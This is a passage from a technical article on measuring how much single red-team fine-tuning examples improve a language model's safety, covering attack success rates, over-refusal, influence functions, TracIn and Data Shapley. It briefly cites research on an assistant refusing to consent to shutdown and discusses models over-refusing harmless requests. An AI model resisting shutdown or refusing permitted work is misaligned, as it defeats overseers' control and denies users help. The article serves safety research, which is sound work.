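# Measuring the marginal safety value of individual adversarial training examples

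## What it means to value one red-team example

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a machine-learning model's behaviour. Its methods give each example a score, which may be positive or negative. These scores could help developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, evaluate their safety data. Developers train these models on hundreds or thousands of harmful requests, each paired with the response the model should learn to give, and then test the finished model. The test result reflects the whole dataset, so developers cannot tell from it which examples made the model safer.

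A red-team example can be related to a model's behaviour in three ways that are easily confused. It may resemble the behaviour, as a refusal to help a burglar resembles a refusal to help a car thief. It may have caused the behaviour, in the sense that training on it pushed the model that way. Or the behaviour may depend on it, so that a model retrained without the example would behave differently. An example can resemble and help cause a behaviour that doesn't depend on it. If the training set also contains fifty similar refusals, a model retrained without this one will still refuse to help burglars.

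### From attack to training pair

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. A red-team example is a prompt written to elicit harmful output, paired with the response the model should learn to give. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) created such training examples from 2,000 questions picked at random from a red-teaming dataset of the AI company Anthropic. They had the model GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses and rephrased the questions as instructions. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The paired response declines to give information that is against the law and offers help with something legal instead.

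Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples of wanted behaviour, such as this refusal, usually mixed with ordinary instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the training objective as the average of −log p(y | x) over all pairs of prompt x and response y, with the general and safety data pooled. Training lowers this average by making each reference response more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The objective has no separate term for safety, so it treats a refusal the same way as a pancake recipe. This is one reason the effect of a refusal depends on the other examples in the training data.

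Red-team prompts differ from the "adversarial examples" of image classification. There the term means a picture whose pixels someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The remedy is to train on the altered picture with its correct label. A red-team prompt is usually ordinary language, and it has no single correct label. Somebody has to write the response, and a curt refusal and a friendly redirection make two different training examples. (Some attacks do append machine-optimised gibberish to a prompt, and these come closer to the pixel case.)

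### The utility function and marginal value

To value an example, a developer first needs a utility function, v(S), that scores a whole training set S. The developer trains the starting model on S with a fixed recipe and runs a fixed safety test on the result, and v(S) is the test score. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) describes the utility function as a learning algorithm that maps data to a model, followed by a metric that maps the model to a number. With no examples, v(∅) is the starting model's score.

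The marginal value of an example z is then

v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S),

the change in the score when z joins S. If S is everything else in the training set, this is the leave-one-out value of z.

An example's value can change with anything the definition holds fixed, most obviously the rest of the training set. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, on one collection of refusals and varied the harmless data used alongside it. When that data was about 22,000 general instructions, the resulting model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. When it was 248 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, the model refused 0.99%. Both models answered fewer than 8% of the harmful prompts on each of three benchmarks, compared with 80% or more before training. The second model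 still refused 56% of the harmless prompts on another benchmark, up from 10%. The comparison treats the refusals as a block, so it does not give the value of any one of them. But if the effect of the whole block depends this much on the other data, no single refusal can have a fixed value.

An example's effect also depends on the starting model. When Xue and colleagues gave the same refusals and general instructions to an uncensored Qwen2.5, it refused 30.4% of the mathematics problems, about a third of the Llama figure. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on a model's willingness to admit that a question has no answer. The rankings for two models of the same family, with one and seven billion parameters, shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples. That is well above the 2.5% expected by chance, but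 more than half of the list changed with model size.

Third, an example's value depends on the training recipe. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of their training prompts and tested the model on the harmless text that remained. The Llama model refused all of these harmless prompts when refusals had all the weight in the training loss, and 71% of them when refusals had a fifth of the weight and harmless data had the rest.

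The value of a red-team example is defined only relative to a training set, a starting model, a training recipe and a measure of safety. Most of the difficulty comes from the measure of safety.

### Attack success, over-refusal and a reversed verdict

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate depends on the test as well as the model. One factor is the number of attempts. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. One published comparison allowed 392 attempts for one attack method and a single attempt for its rival.

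Another is the judge, usually a second model that decides which answers count as harmful. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues work through, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The same could happen between a model trained with z and one trained without it, if z changes the style of the answers.

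Poorly chosen test prompts can also distort an example's measured value. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Measured on that set, a training example that taught a model to refuse this request would count as improving safety.

A red-team example's value should be reduced by any over-refusal it causes, meaning refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues explain that training on a red-team example also ties refusal to the harmless parts of the prompt. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also includes a filing cabinet, an office, and someone who wants to retrieve papers, and the model learns to associate refusal with those too. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal build up as they added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Between 500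 and 1,000 were enough to reduce harmful answers substantially, but with 2,000, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from XSTest, a test suite with questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

In a hypothetical case, a developer measures the value of one red-team example, z, by testing a model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, once without z in the training set and once with it.

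| | Without z | With z | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered | 20 (10%) | 18 (9%) | −1 point |
| Harmless prompts refused | 12 (6%) | 18 (9%) | +3 points |

The value of z depends on how v is defined, even when the example and the model stay the same. If v is one minus the attack success rate, adding z raises it from 0.90 to 0.91, so z is worth +0.01. If v also subtracts the over-refusal rate, adding z lowers it from 0.84 to 0.82, so z is worth −0.02. If over-refusal counts λ times as much as attack success, z is worth 0.01 − 0.03λ, which is positive when λ is below 1/3 and negative when it is above.

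Real fine-tuning runs show the same pattern. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 refusals and 100 helpful answers to harmless requests, then had another model judge its responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Their precision and recall figures imply that the model went from answering 26 of the harmful prompts to answering 3, and from refusing 4 of the harmless prompts to refusing 38. Together, the 200 examples made the model better for anyone who sets λ below about two thirds, and worse otherwise.

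An example's measured value can depend on the subject matter of the test prompts as well. Habibi and colleagues also estimated the effect of single pairs by simulating one training step on each. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog made the model more likely to refuse violent scenes, as one would expect. It also made the model more likely to refuse requests about religious and ethnic groups, and slightly more likely to comply with requests about copyright permission.

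Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, treat the utility as a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the common valuation methods, an example's score under this utility is the same weighted sum of its two separate scores, so a developer can store both and recombine them when priorities change. The developer still has to choose λ but can easily revise it. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead maximises helpfulness and treats safety and the avoidance of over-refusal as constraints. This replaces λ with two limits, and setting them takes just as much judgement.

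The choice of performance measure affects the ranking of training examples much more on some datasets than on others. Tamine and colleagues compared rankings under accuracy and F1, two standard measures of classifier quality, on small tabular datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. For Data Shapley, which averages an example's marginal value over many possible sets, the correlation was 0.95 on one dataset and −0.47 on another.

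### The behavioural proxy

Attack success has another drawback for anyone who wants to avoid retraining the model for every example. Methods that need less compute, such as influence functions, use gradients to estimate how a tiny change in the model's parameters would change some quantity. A count of harmful answers is a poor choice for that quantity because it stays constant until an answer switches between harmful and harmless, and then jumps.

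Researchers therefore substitute something smooth, usually the log-likelihood of refusals. Luo and colleagues set aside 300 harmful prompts, each with a reference refusal, and computed

f = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where M is the number of prompts and Tⱼ the number of tokens in refusal yⱼ. An example scores well if giving it slightly more weight in training would raise f.

The log-likelihood of refusal, used as a proxy for behaviour, can change a lot without the behaviour changing. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying at its first token and always picks the more likely option. If the probability of refusing rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the log-likelihood increases by 2.3 and the model still complies. If it rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the log-likelihood increases by only 0.04, but the model now refuses. Ranking by log-likelihood gain would put the first change far above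 the second.

The proxy can also differ from actual refusal rates because it measures particular wording, and a model may refuse in other words. Habibi and colleagues used the probability of the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of refusals, and they had added "I can't provide this" to the front of their training refusals. The fine-tuning run described above raised the model's correctness score on this proxy from 0.812 to 0.843 on 5,000 prompts, but accuracy on the judged answers to 200 of those prompts fell from 0.850 to 0.795. This may be because the proxy overstated the increase in refusals on harmful prompts and understated it on harmless ones. On harmful prompts, the proxy rose by 35 points and actual refusals by only 23, probably in part because the starting model was already refusing some of them in different words. On harmless prompts, the proxy rose by about 29 points and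 actual refusals by 34.

A proxy built only from harmful prompts, like the one Luo and colleagues used, does not measure over-refusal. When they replaced the responses in the proxy's highest-ranked examples with refusals, the model's safety score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, where higher is better, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

### Four uses of a valuation

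How much these difficulties matter depends on what the developer wants the scores for.

One use is to find harmful examples, which make the model less safe or make it refuse too much. This requires a signed estimate of each example's effect in the current training set, but only the bottom of the ranking needs to be right. Mistakes are tolerable if a person reviews the flagged examples before deleting them. Leave-one-out values can miss bad examples that resemble each other, because removing one of ten similar examples changes little while the other nine remain. The choice of utility has a modest effect at this end of the ranking. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, again on small public datasets, it changed whether a filter that drops the bottom tenth removed an example for only 2% to 5% of examples.

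Choosing a smaller training set is harder, because it requires knowing the value of the whole set, which is not the sum of its examples' individual scores. The hundred highest-scoring examples may be a hundred versions of the same burglary prompt. The developer needs to compare v of the chosen subset with v of a random subset of equal size. Tamine and colleagues also point out that if the top of the ranking changes with the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer has to choose a new subset and retrain whenever that balance changes.

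A developer deciding which new red-team prompts to collect cannot score them, because they do not exist yet. Scores for old examples help only if they reveal something general about the kind of prompt that works. Bianchi and colleagues found one such pattern without an attribution method. They trained separate models on their data phrased as questions and as instructions, and the models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. The developer needs a forecast of a new example's marginal value given everything already collected, which may be far below the average value of past examples.

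The last use is to credit contributors, for instance by paying those who supplied the data. This use depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and the scores should add up to the total improvement. Leave-one-out values can fall far short of that total. If two contributors supply the same useful prompts, removing either one changes nothing while the other remains, so both would earn nothing. Data Shapley avoids this by averaging each contributor's effect over the possible sets of other contributors, and its values add up to the total. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine sources of preference data (pairs of responses with the better one marked), using three different reward models to measure quality. The values were broadly consistent across the three, although two sources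 were outliers under one of them.

Payment also gives people a reason to argue over the utility function or rig it. Averaging over all possible training sets requires scoring models trained on only a handful of examples, and there is no agreed way to do that. Diehl and Wilson found that on one dataset of credit records, different defensible ways of handling these tiny sets could change the median example's payout by about five times the average payout. The person who chooses the method therefore has some influence over who gets paid.

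## What influence functions calculate

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or slightly less. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. It avoids the retraining needed to measure the effect of leaving an example out entirely, because the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight can be estimated with calculus.

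### Deriving the score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. For a red-team example, the loss is the negative log-probability of the reference response. Assume that training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise

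J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

and the best parameters, θ(ε), would depend on ε. At ε = 0 they are those of the existing model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, this means that for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

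H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A developer cares about some measured quantity f, such as the log-likelihood of refusals that Luo and colleagues used. The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a movement of f:

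I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the influence score. Removing z should change f by about −I_f(z)/n.

### Reading the score

The last factor, with its minus sign, is the direction in which a training step on z would push the parameters. The push is larger when the model predicts the response badly, so such examples tend to have more influence than ones the model already reproduces. The first factor, ∇f, is the direction that raises f fastest. Without the Hessian, the score would measure only how closely the two directions align.

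The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If the other examples strongly constrain the parameters in some direction, the loss curves sharply there and a push from z moves the parameters only slightly. If they barely constrain that direction, the same push moves the parameters much further. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. They trained a classifier on about 20,000 hospital patients, only four of whom were young children, and calculated how much each patient influenced its error on another child. The four children's influence scores were 30 to 40 times as large as any other patient's.

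The inverse Hessian can also change whether an example appears helpful or harmful. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that without it, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, though many were harmful. Likewise, a refusal in the training set may resemble the one a developer wants and still make the model less likely to produce it.

A positive score means that more weight on z would raise f and that removing z would lower it. A positive score therefore marks an example that makes refusal more likely if f is the log-likelihood of refusals, but less likely if f is the loss on a reference refusal. Sign conventions also differ between papers, and confusing them leads to deleting examples from the wrong end of the ranking. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score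 means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted by least squares to the four training examples 1, 1, 1 and 5. The best fit is their mean, so θ = 2. Let f be θ. With a loss of ½(θ − z)² per example, ∇f is 1, H is 1 and ∇L(z) is 2 − z. The score of each example is therefore z − 2, which is +3 for the 5 and −1 for each 1. Dividing an example's score by −4 gives the predicted effect on f of removing it.

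| Removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| One of the 1s | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| All three 1s | +0.75 | +3 |

The predictions for removing single examples have the right sign and roughly the right size. Adding the predictions for the three 1s gives the prediction for removing all of them, which is only a quarter of the true value. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but the 1s supply three quarters of that curvature. Removing them leaves much less curvature than the formula assumes, so θ moves further than predicted, to 5.

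A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Adding 996 examples that affect only other parameters leaves every figure in the table unchanged, because those examples do not constrain the model in this direction. Similarly, three burglary refusals in a dataset of 1,000 could each have a low score because the other two teach the same behaviour, and a developer who deleted all three because of those scores could lose the behaviour. Exact leave-one-out retraining would also underestimate the loss, because the three true individual effects sum to 1 while the joint effect is 3.

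*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to reduce the error for groups. The term accounts for some of the interaction between the removed examples, and for linear models it brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining. In the example above, the next term of the series raises the prediction for the three 1s from 0.75 to 1.31, which is still less than half of the true value.

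### How fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has brought the model to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning often stops well short of a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum, the nonzero gradient adds roughly the same constant to every example's estimated effect on the parameters, which does not change the ranking of examples. They do not show this for a model that is still far from a minimum.

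The formula also needs a single minimum with an invertible Hessian. A strictly convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped in every direction, guarantees this. A language model has far more parameters than a safety dataset has examples, and therefore many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. The curvature is zero in some directions, where the formula would divide by zero, and may be negative in others.

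Researchers usually replace the Hessian H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature for the losses that language models use, and then add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but λ affects how the training examples are ranked. Suppose that the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Without damping, a gradient of the same size counts 100 times as much in the flatter direction. With λ = 0.1, it counts only 10 times as much. With a very large λ, all directions count almost equally, whatever their curvature.

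Finally, the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from a tiny change in an example's weight in training. This is often reasonable for one example among thousands, but less so when a developer removes a tenth of the dataset, particularly if the removed examples are alike.

### What the score approximates in a neural network

Koh and Liang's own tests were encouraging. For a linear classifier trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted effects of leaving out one example closely matched the actual effects. For a small neural network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, the test covered only the 100 most influential examples, and each retraining run started from the trained model.

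Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the match is usually much worse. They split the discrepancy between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining begins from the original starting point, but the formula describes a change around the trained model.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, which retraining does not.
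- The trained model has not converged, so further training would change it even with the same data.
- The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
- Software only approximates the inverse-curvature calculation.

Across tasks that included image classification and a small language model, the first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity in question the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For an extra weight ε on z, it is the set of parameters that minimises

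(1/n) Σᵢ D(new output on xᵢ, old output on xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the parameters of the finished model and D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far its outputs have moved. For language-model losses, keeping D small is equivalent to training the model on its own earlier predictions. With a negative ε, the formula describes a finished model that unlearns z while keeping its other answers, and its parameters, close to what they were.

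An experiment tested this by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several image classifiers. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three definitions of removal.

| Network | Retrain from the original start | Retrain from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
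| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the first two columns are imprecise because each is based on only 20 removals, but the gap between them and the last column is too large and consistent to be chance. Agreement on the order of examples, which matters more for selecting data, varied more between networks. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 for two of the networks and 0.52 for LeNet.

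The first column is the relevant one for valuing red-team examples, because marginal safety value compares two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. The PBRF instead describes a small edit to the finished model. Bae and colleagues note that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It provides much weaker support for a claim that the model would be no less safe if it had been trained without a particular refusal.

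*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a more favourable reading. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models, and removing one example from a large dataset shifts the range of likely outcomes very little. Comparing single runs may show mostly noise, even if the influence function predicts the average shift correctly. The paper also derives influence functions without assuming convexity, as the limit of a more exact method when training runs long enough and settles in a minimum. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training. Fine-tuning with only one pass through the data has little time to reach that limit.

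### EK-FAC

Even the damped formula is impractical to compute exactly, because the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

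EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent and gives each its own smaller curvature matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of two vectors, the signals coming into the layer and the error signals coming back from its outputs. EK-FAC summarises each kind of signal in a separate matrix and combines the two matrices as if the signals varied independently. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 256 trillion entries with two of 16 million each.

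The two small matrices give a set of directions for describing the layer's weights. The "eigenvalue correction" then measures the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, because estimates based on the independence assumption tend to be wrong. To apply the inverse, the software expresses a gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. It does this once, for ∇f. Scoring each training example then requires only that example's gradient and a dot product with the result.

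EK-FAC reduces the computation needed to estimate curvature, and Bae and colleagues identified curvature estimation as one of the smaller sources of error. A better estimate brings the score closer to the PBRF but does not narrow the gap between the PBRF and retraining. Grosse and colleagues state that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects people care about. They also worked with pretrained models, left fine-tuning for later research, and included only multilayer perceptron layers. Luo and colleagues have since used EK-FAC on fine-tuning data, where removing or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects.

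### Gradient products and the training path

A more drastic simplification is to drop the curvature. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrive at such a score, TracIn, by a different route. Whenever training takes a step on example z, the loss on a test example changes, and TracIn credits that change to z. For a small step of size η, the reduction in test loss is approximately

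η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z),

and z's score is the sum over all the steps that used it. Before this approximation, and with one example per step, the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total reduction in test loss. Influence scores have no such property.

Replaying every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues compute the product at a few saved checkpoints and add up the results. Many applications use only the last checkpoint. This can be a poor choice because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. In a test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full score better than the final one. Unusual examples can also dominate the ranking because their gradients are long. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes the common remedy of dividing by the gradients' lengths, so that only their directions count.

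TracIn measures how an example moved the model when training reached it, not how much of that movement remains at the end of training. If the earlier one-number model starts at θ = 0 and sees the examples once each in the order 1, 1, 1, 5, moving halfway towards each one, it finishes at 2.94.

| Example | Change in θ at its own step | Change in final θ if training skips it |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | +0.50 | −0.06 |
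| Second 1 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Third 1 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| 5 | +2.06 | −2.06 |

The middle column shows the credit TracIn would assign. The three 1s are identical, yet the first receives four times as much credit as the third. If the 5 comes first instead, it receives a credit of 2.50, but skipping it would lower the final value by only 0.31, because the later examples have overwritten most of its effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the checkpoint version of TracIn fixes the unequal credit by giving identical examples identical scores. The scores match because this version ignores when training used each example.

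Methods that follow the training path estimate the last column. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider an example used at step s of a run with T steps. Leaving it out of that step changes f at the end by about

η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_k H_k)] ∇L(z, θ_s),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, H_k is the curvature at step k, and the product runs over all the steps after s. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or redirects the original push. In the toy model every factor is one half, which is why the 5's push of 2.50 shrinks to 0.31 after three more steps.

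This suits fine-tuning better in one respect, because it doesn't assume that training has converged or that the order of the data is irrelevant. It also shows how later examples make earlier ones redundant. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, an early text on quantum computing loses influence if similar texts follow, but keeps it if none do. However, the values apply only to one training run and would change if the same data were shuffled differently, so an early refusal could look dispensable only because similar ones happened to come after it.

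### From a test answer to an internal direction

All of these scores need a target, f. When the target is a reference answer, the scores depend on its wording as well as the behaviour it shows. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining text behind an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little else to do with it. Only the 52-billion-parameter model's results included passages on the same theme, such as a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

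Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the reference answer with a direction inside the model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Let a(x) be the activations on text x at a chosen layer, and let v be a direction along which they are large when the text shows some trait. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can supply such a direction. The new target is the strength of the trait on a test text,

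f_v = v · a(x_test),

and the influence formula becomes

I_v(z) = −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The published version omits the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the trait. Kowal and colleagues tested directions for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and a developer could use a direction for refusal instead. In their filtering tests, this score usually did better than the standard one.

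It still requires gradients and curvature, but three further approximations reduce it to a plain probe score. The first is to replace H with the identity matrix, as in a simple gradient product. Let J be the table of slopes that says how each activation responds to each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f_v = J_testᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g, so the score is

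−vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g.

The product M = J_test J_trainᵀ describes how much a change learned from the training example carries over to the test text. The next approximation also sets M to the identity, which leaves −v · g, a score that no longer depends on the test text. This assumes that what the model learns carries over equally well from every training example, whether it is a burglary refusal or a pancake recipe.

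The quantity −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues take this to be roughly the difference between the activations on the training response y and those on the response y′ that the model would have written itself. That gives a score they call Projection Difference:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

The paper states this relation without proving it, and it is the weakest step in the derivation. The score is still plausible without the derivation because it measures how much more of the trait the training response contains than the model's usual response does.

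Dropping the model's own response leaves

v · a(x, y),

the Vector Filter, which is an ordinary probe score and about 20 times as fast to compute as the full version. It shows how strongly the trait is present in the training text, which is a measure of resemblance. As Kowal and colleagues acknowledge, it can give a high score to a response that the model would have produced anyway and from which it has little to learn. The score also takes no account of the rest of the training set, so the fiftieth copy of a burglary refusal scores exactly as high as the first.

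## What Data Shapley calculates and how it treats duplicates

Data Shapley, unlike a probe score or a leave-one-out value, uses training sets of every size, including sets with many copies of a burglary refusal and sets with none.

### The formula and its axioms

Data Shapley uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, were among the first to apply it to training data, treating examples as the members and the model's performance as the earnings. A member can be a single example or everything that one contributor supplied. They intended the method to replace leave-one-out values, which they considered inequitable.

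For an example z in a training set N of n examples, the value is

φ(z) = (1/n) [M₀(z) + M₁(z) + … + Mₙ₋₁(z)],

where Mₖ(z) is the average of v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S) over all sets S of k other examples. Every set size therefore counts equally. Another way to get the same number is to add the examples to an empty set in random order and record how much the score changes when z joins. The average over all possible orders is exactly φ(z), and a sample of orders gives an estimate.

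The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- An example that never changes the score, whatever set it joins, gets zero.
- Two examples that always change the score by the same amount get equal values.
- The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total improvement over the starting model.
- If the utility is the sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each.

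Leave-one-out values satisfy all of these axioms except the third. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that leave-one-out and Data Shapley both belong to a family called semivalues, which differ only in how much weight they give to sets of each size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest sets. The third axiom matters most when there is money to divide, and some researchers consider it less relevant to improving a model. None of the four axioms concerns how well a model would perform if it were trained on the highest-scoring examples together.

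### Two near-copies and a third prompt

Suppose a safety dataset has three red-team examples. A and A′ are nearly identical burglary requests, and B is a request for a forged prescription. Training on A, A′, or both improves the safety score by 6 points. B adds 2 points to any set, so all three together give 8.

A adds 6 to the empty set. Among sets of one other example, it adds nothing to {A′} and 6 to {B}, for an average of 3. It adds nothing to {A′, B}. A's Shapley value is the average of 6, 3 and 0, which is 3.

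| Example | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| A′ | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 8 |

The two burglary prompts share the Shapley credit for the 6 points that either could have supplied. The Shapley values add up to the full 8 points, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 2.

If the developer can keep only two of the three prompts, choosing those with the highest Shapley values means keeping A and A′, which together give 6 points, while A and B would give 8. Choosing by leave-one-out value works better here because the developer would keep B and one of the copies. It works worse if the developer can keep only one prompt, because they would keep B, which gives 2 points, instead of A, which gives 6.

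The best order for choosing the prompts is A, then B, then A′. A ranking can produce that order only if A and A′ have different scores, but the second axiom requires their scores to be equal. Giving fair credit is therefore a different aim from selecting prompts well, which requires keeping one copy and dropping the rest.

Adding copies makes the scores harder to interpret. If the dataset held four versions of the burglary prompt, each would have a Shapley value of 1.5, less than B's 2, although any one of them alone would still be worth three times as much as B alone. A low score can mean that a prompt has little effect or that many others have the same effect.

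Copying also distorts payments. If different people supplied A and A′, each would earn 3. If the person who supplied A then submitted a second copy of it, the three versions would be worth 2 each. That person would earn 4 and the other would earn 2, even though the model would be no safer.

*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) defines an example's value as its expected Shapley value over datasets of a fixed size drawn from the same source, which makes the value less dependent on a particular dataset. A's value then depends on how common burglary prompts are in the source rather than on whether A′ happened to be in the sample. This is a reasonable way to estimate what prompts like A are usually worth, but it is less useful to a developer who already has A′ and wants to know whether to add A.

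### When the highest scores make the best set

Data Shapley scores leave out information that selection needs, so a better rule for interpreting them would not solve the selection problem in general. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show this with two scenarios, each with three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first, each owner has data on a different topic. In the second, owners 1 and 2 have the same data, which covers two topics, and owner 3 has data on the third.

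| Data used | Score if each owner covers one topic | Score if owners 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 or owner 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both scenarios, so a developer cannot tell from the values which scenario applies. A developer choosing two owners could take any pair in the first scenario but should avoid taking owners 1 and 2 together in the second.

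Their first theorem generalises the example to any procedure that uses only the Shapley values to decide whether one training set has higher utility than another. If the utility function can be anything, the procedure's worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The same holds for leave-one-out values. This happens because information is lost when the Shapley values compress the utility function's 2ⁿ − 1 scores, one for each non-empty set of the n examples, into n numbers.

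A second theorem gives a condition under which selection by Shapley value is optimal. The utility must have the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ),

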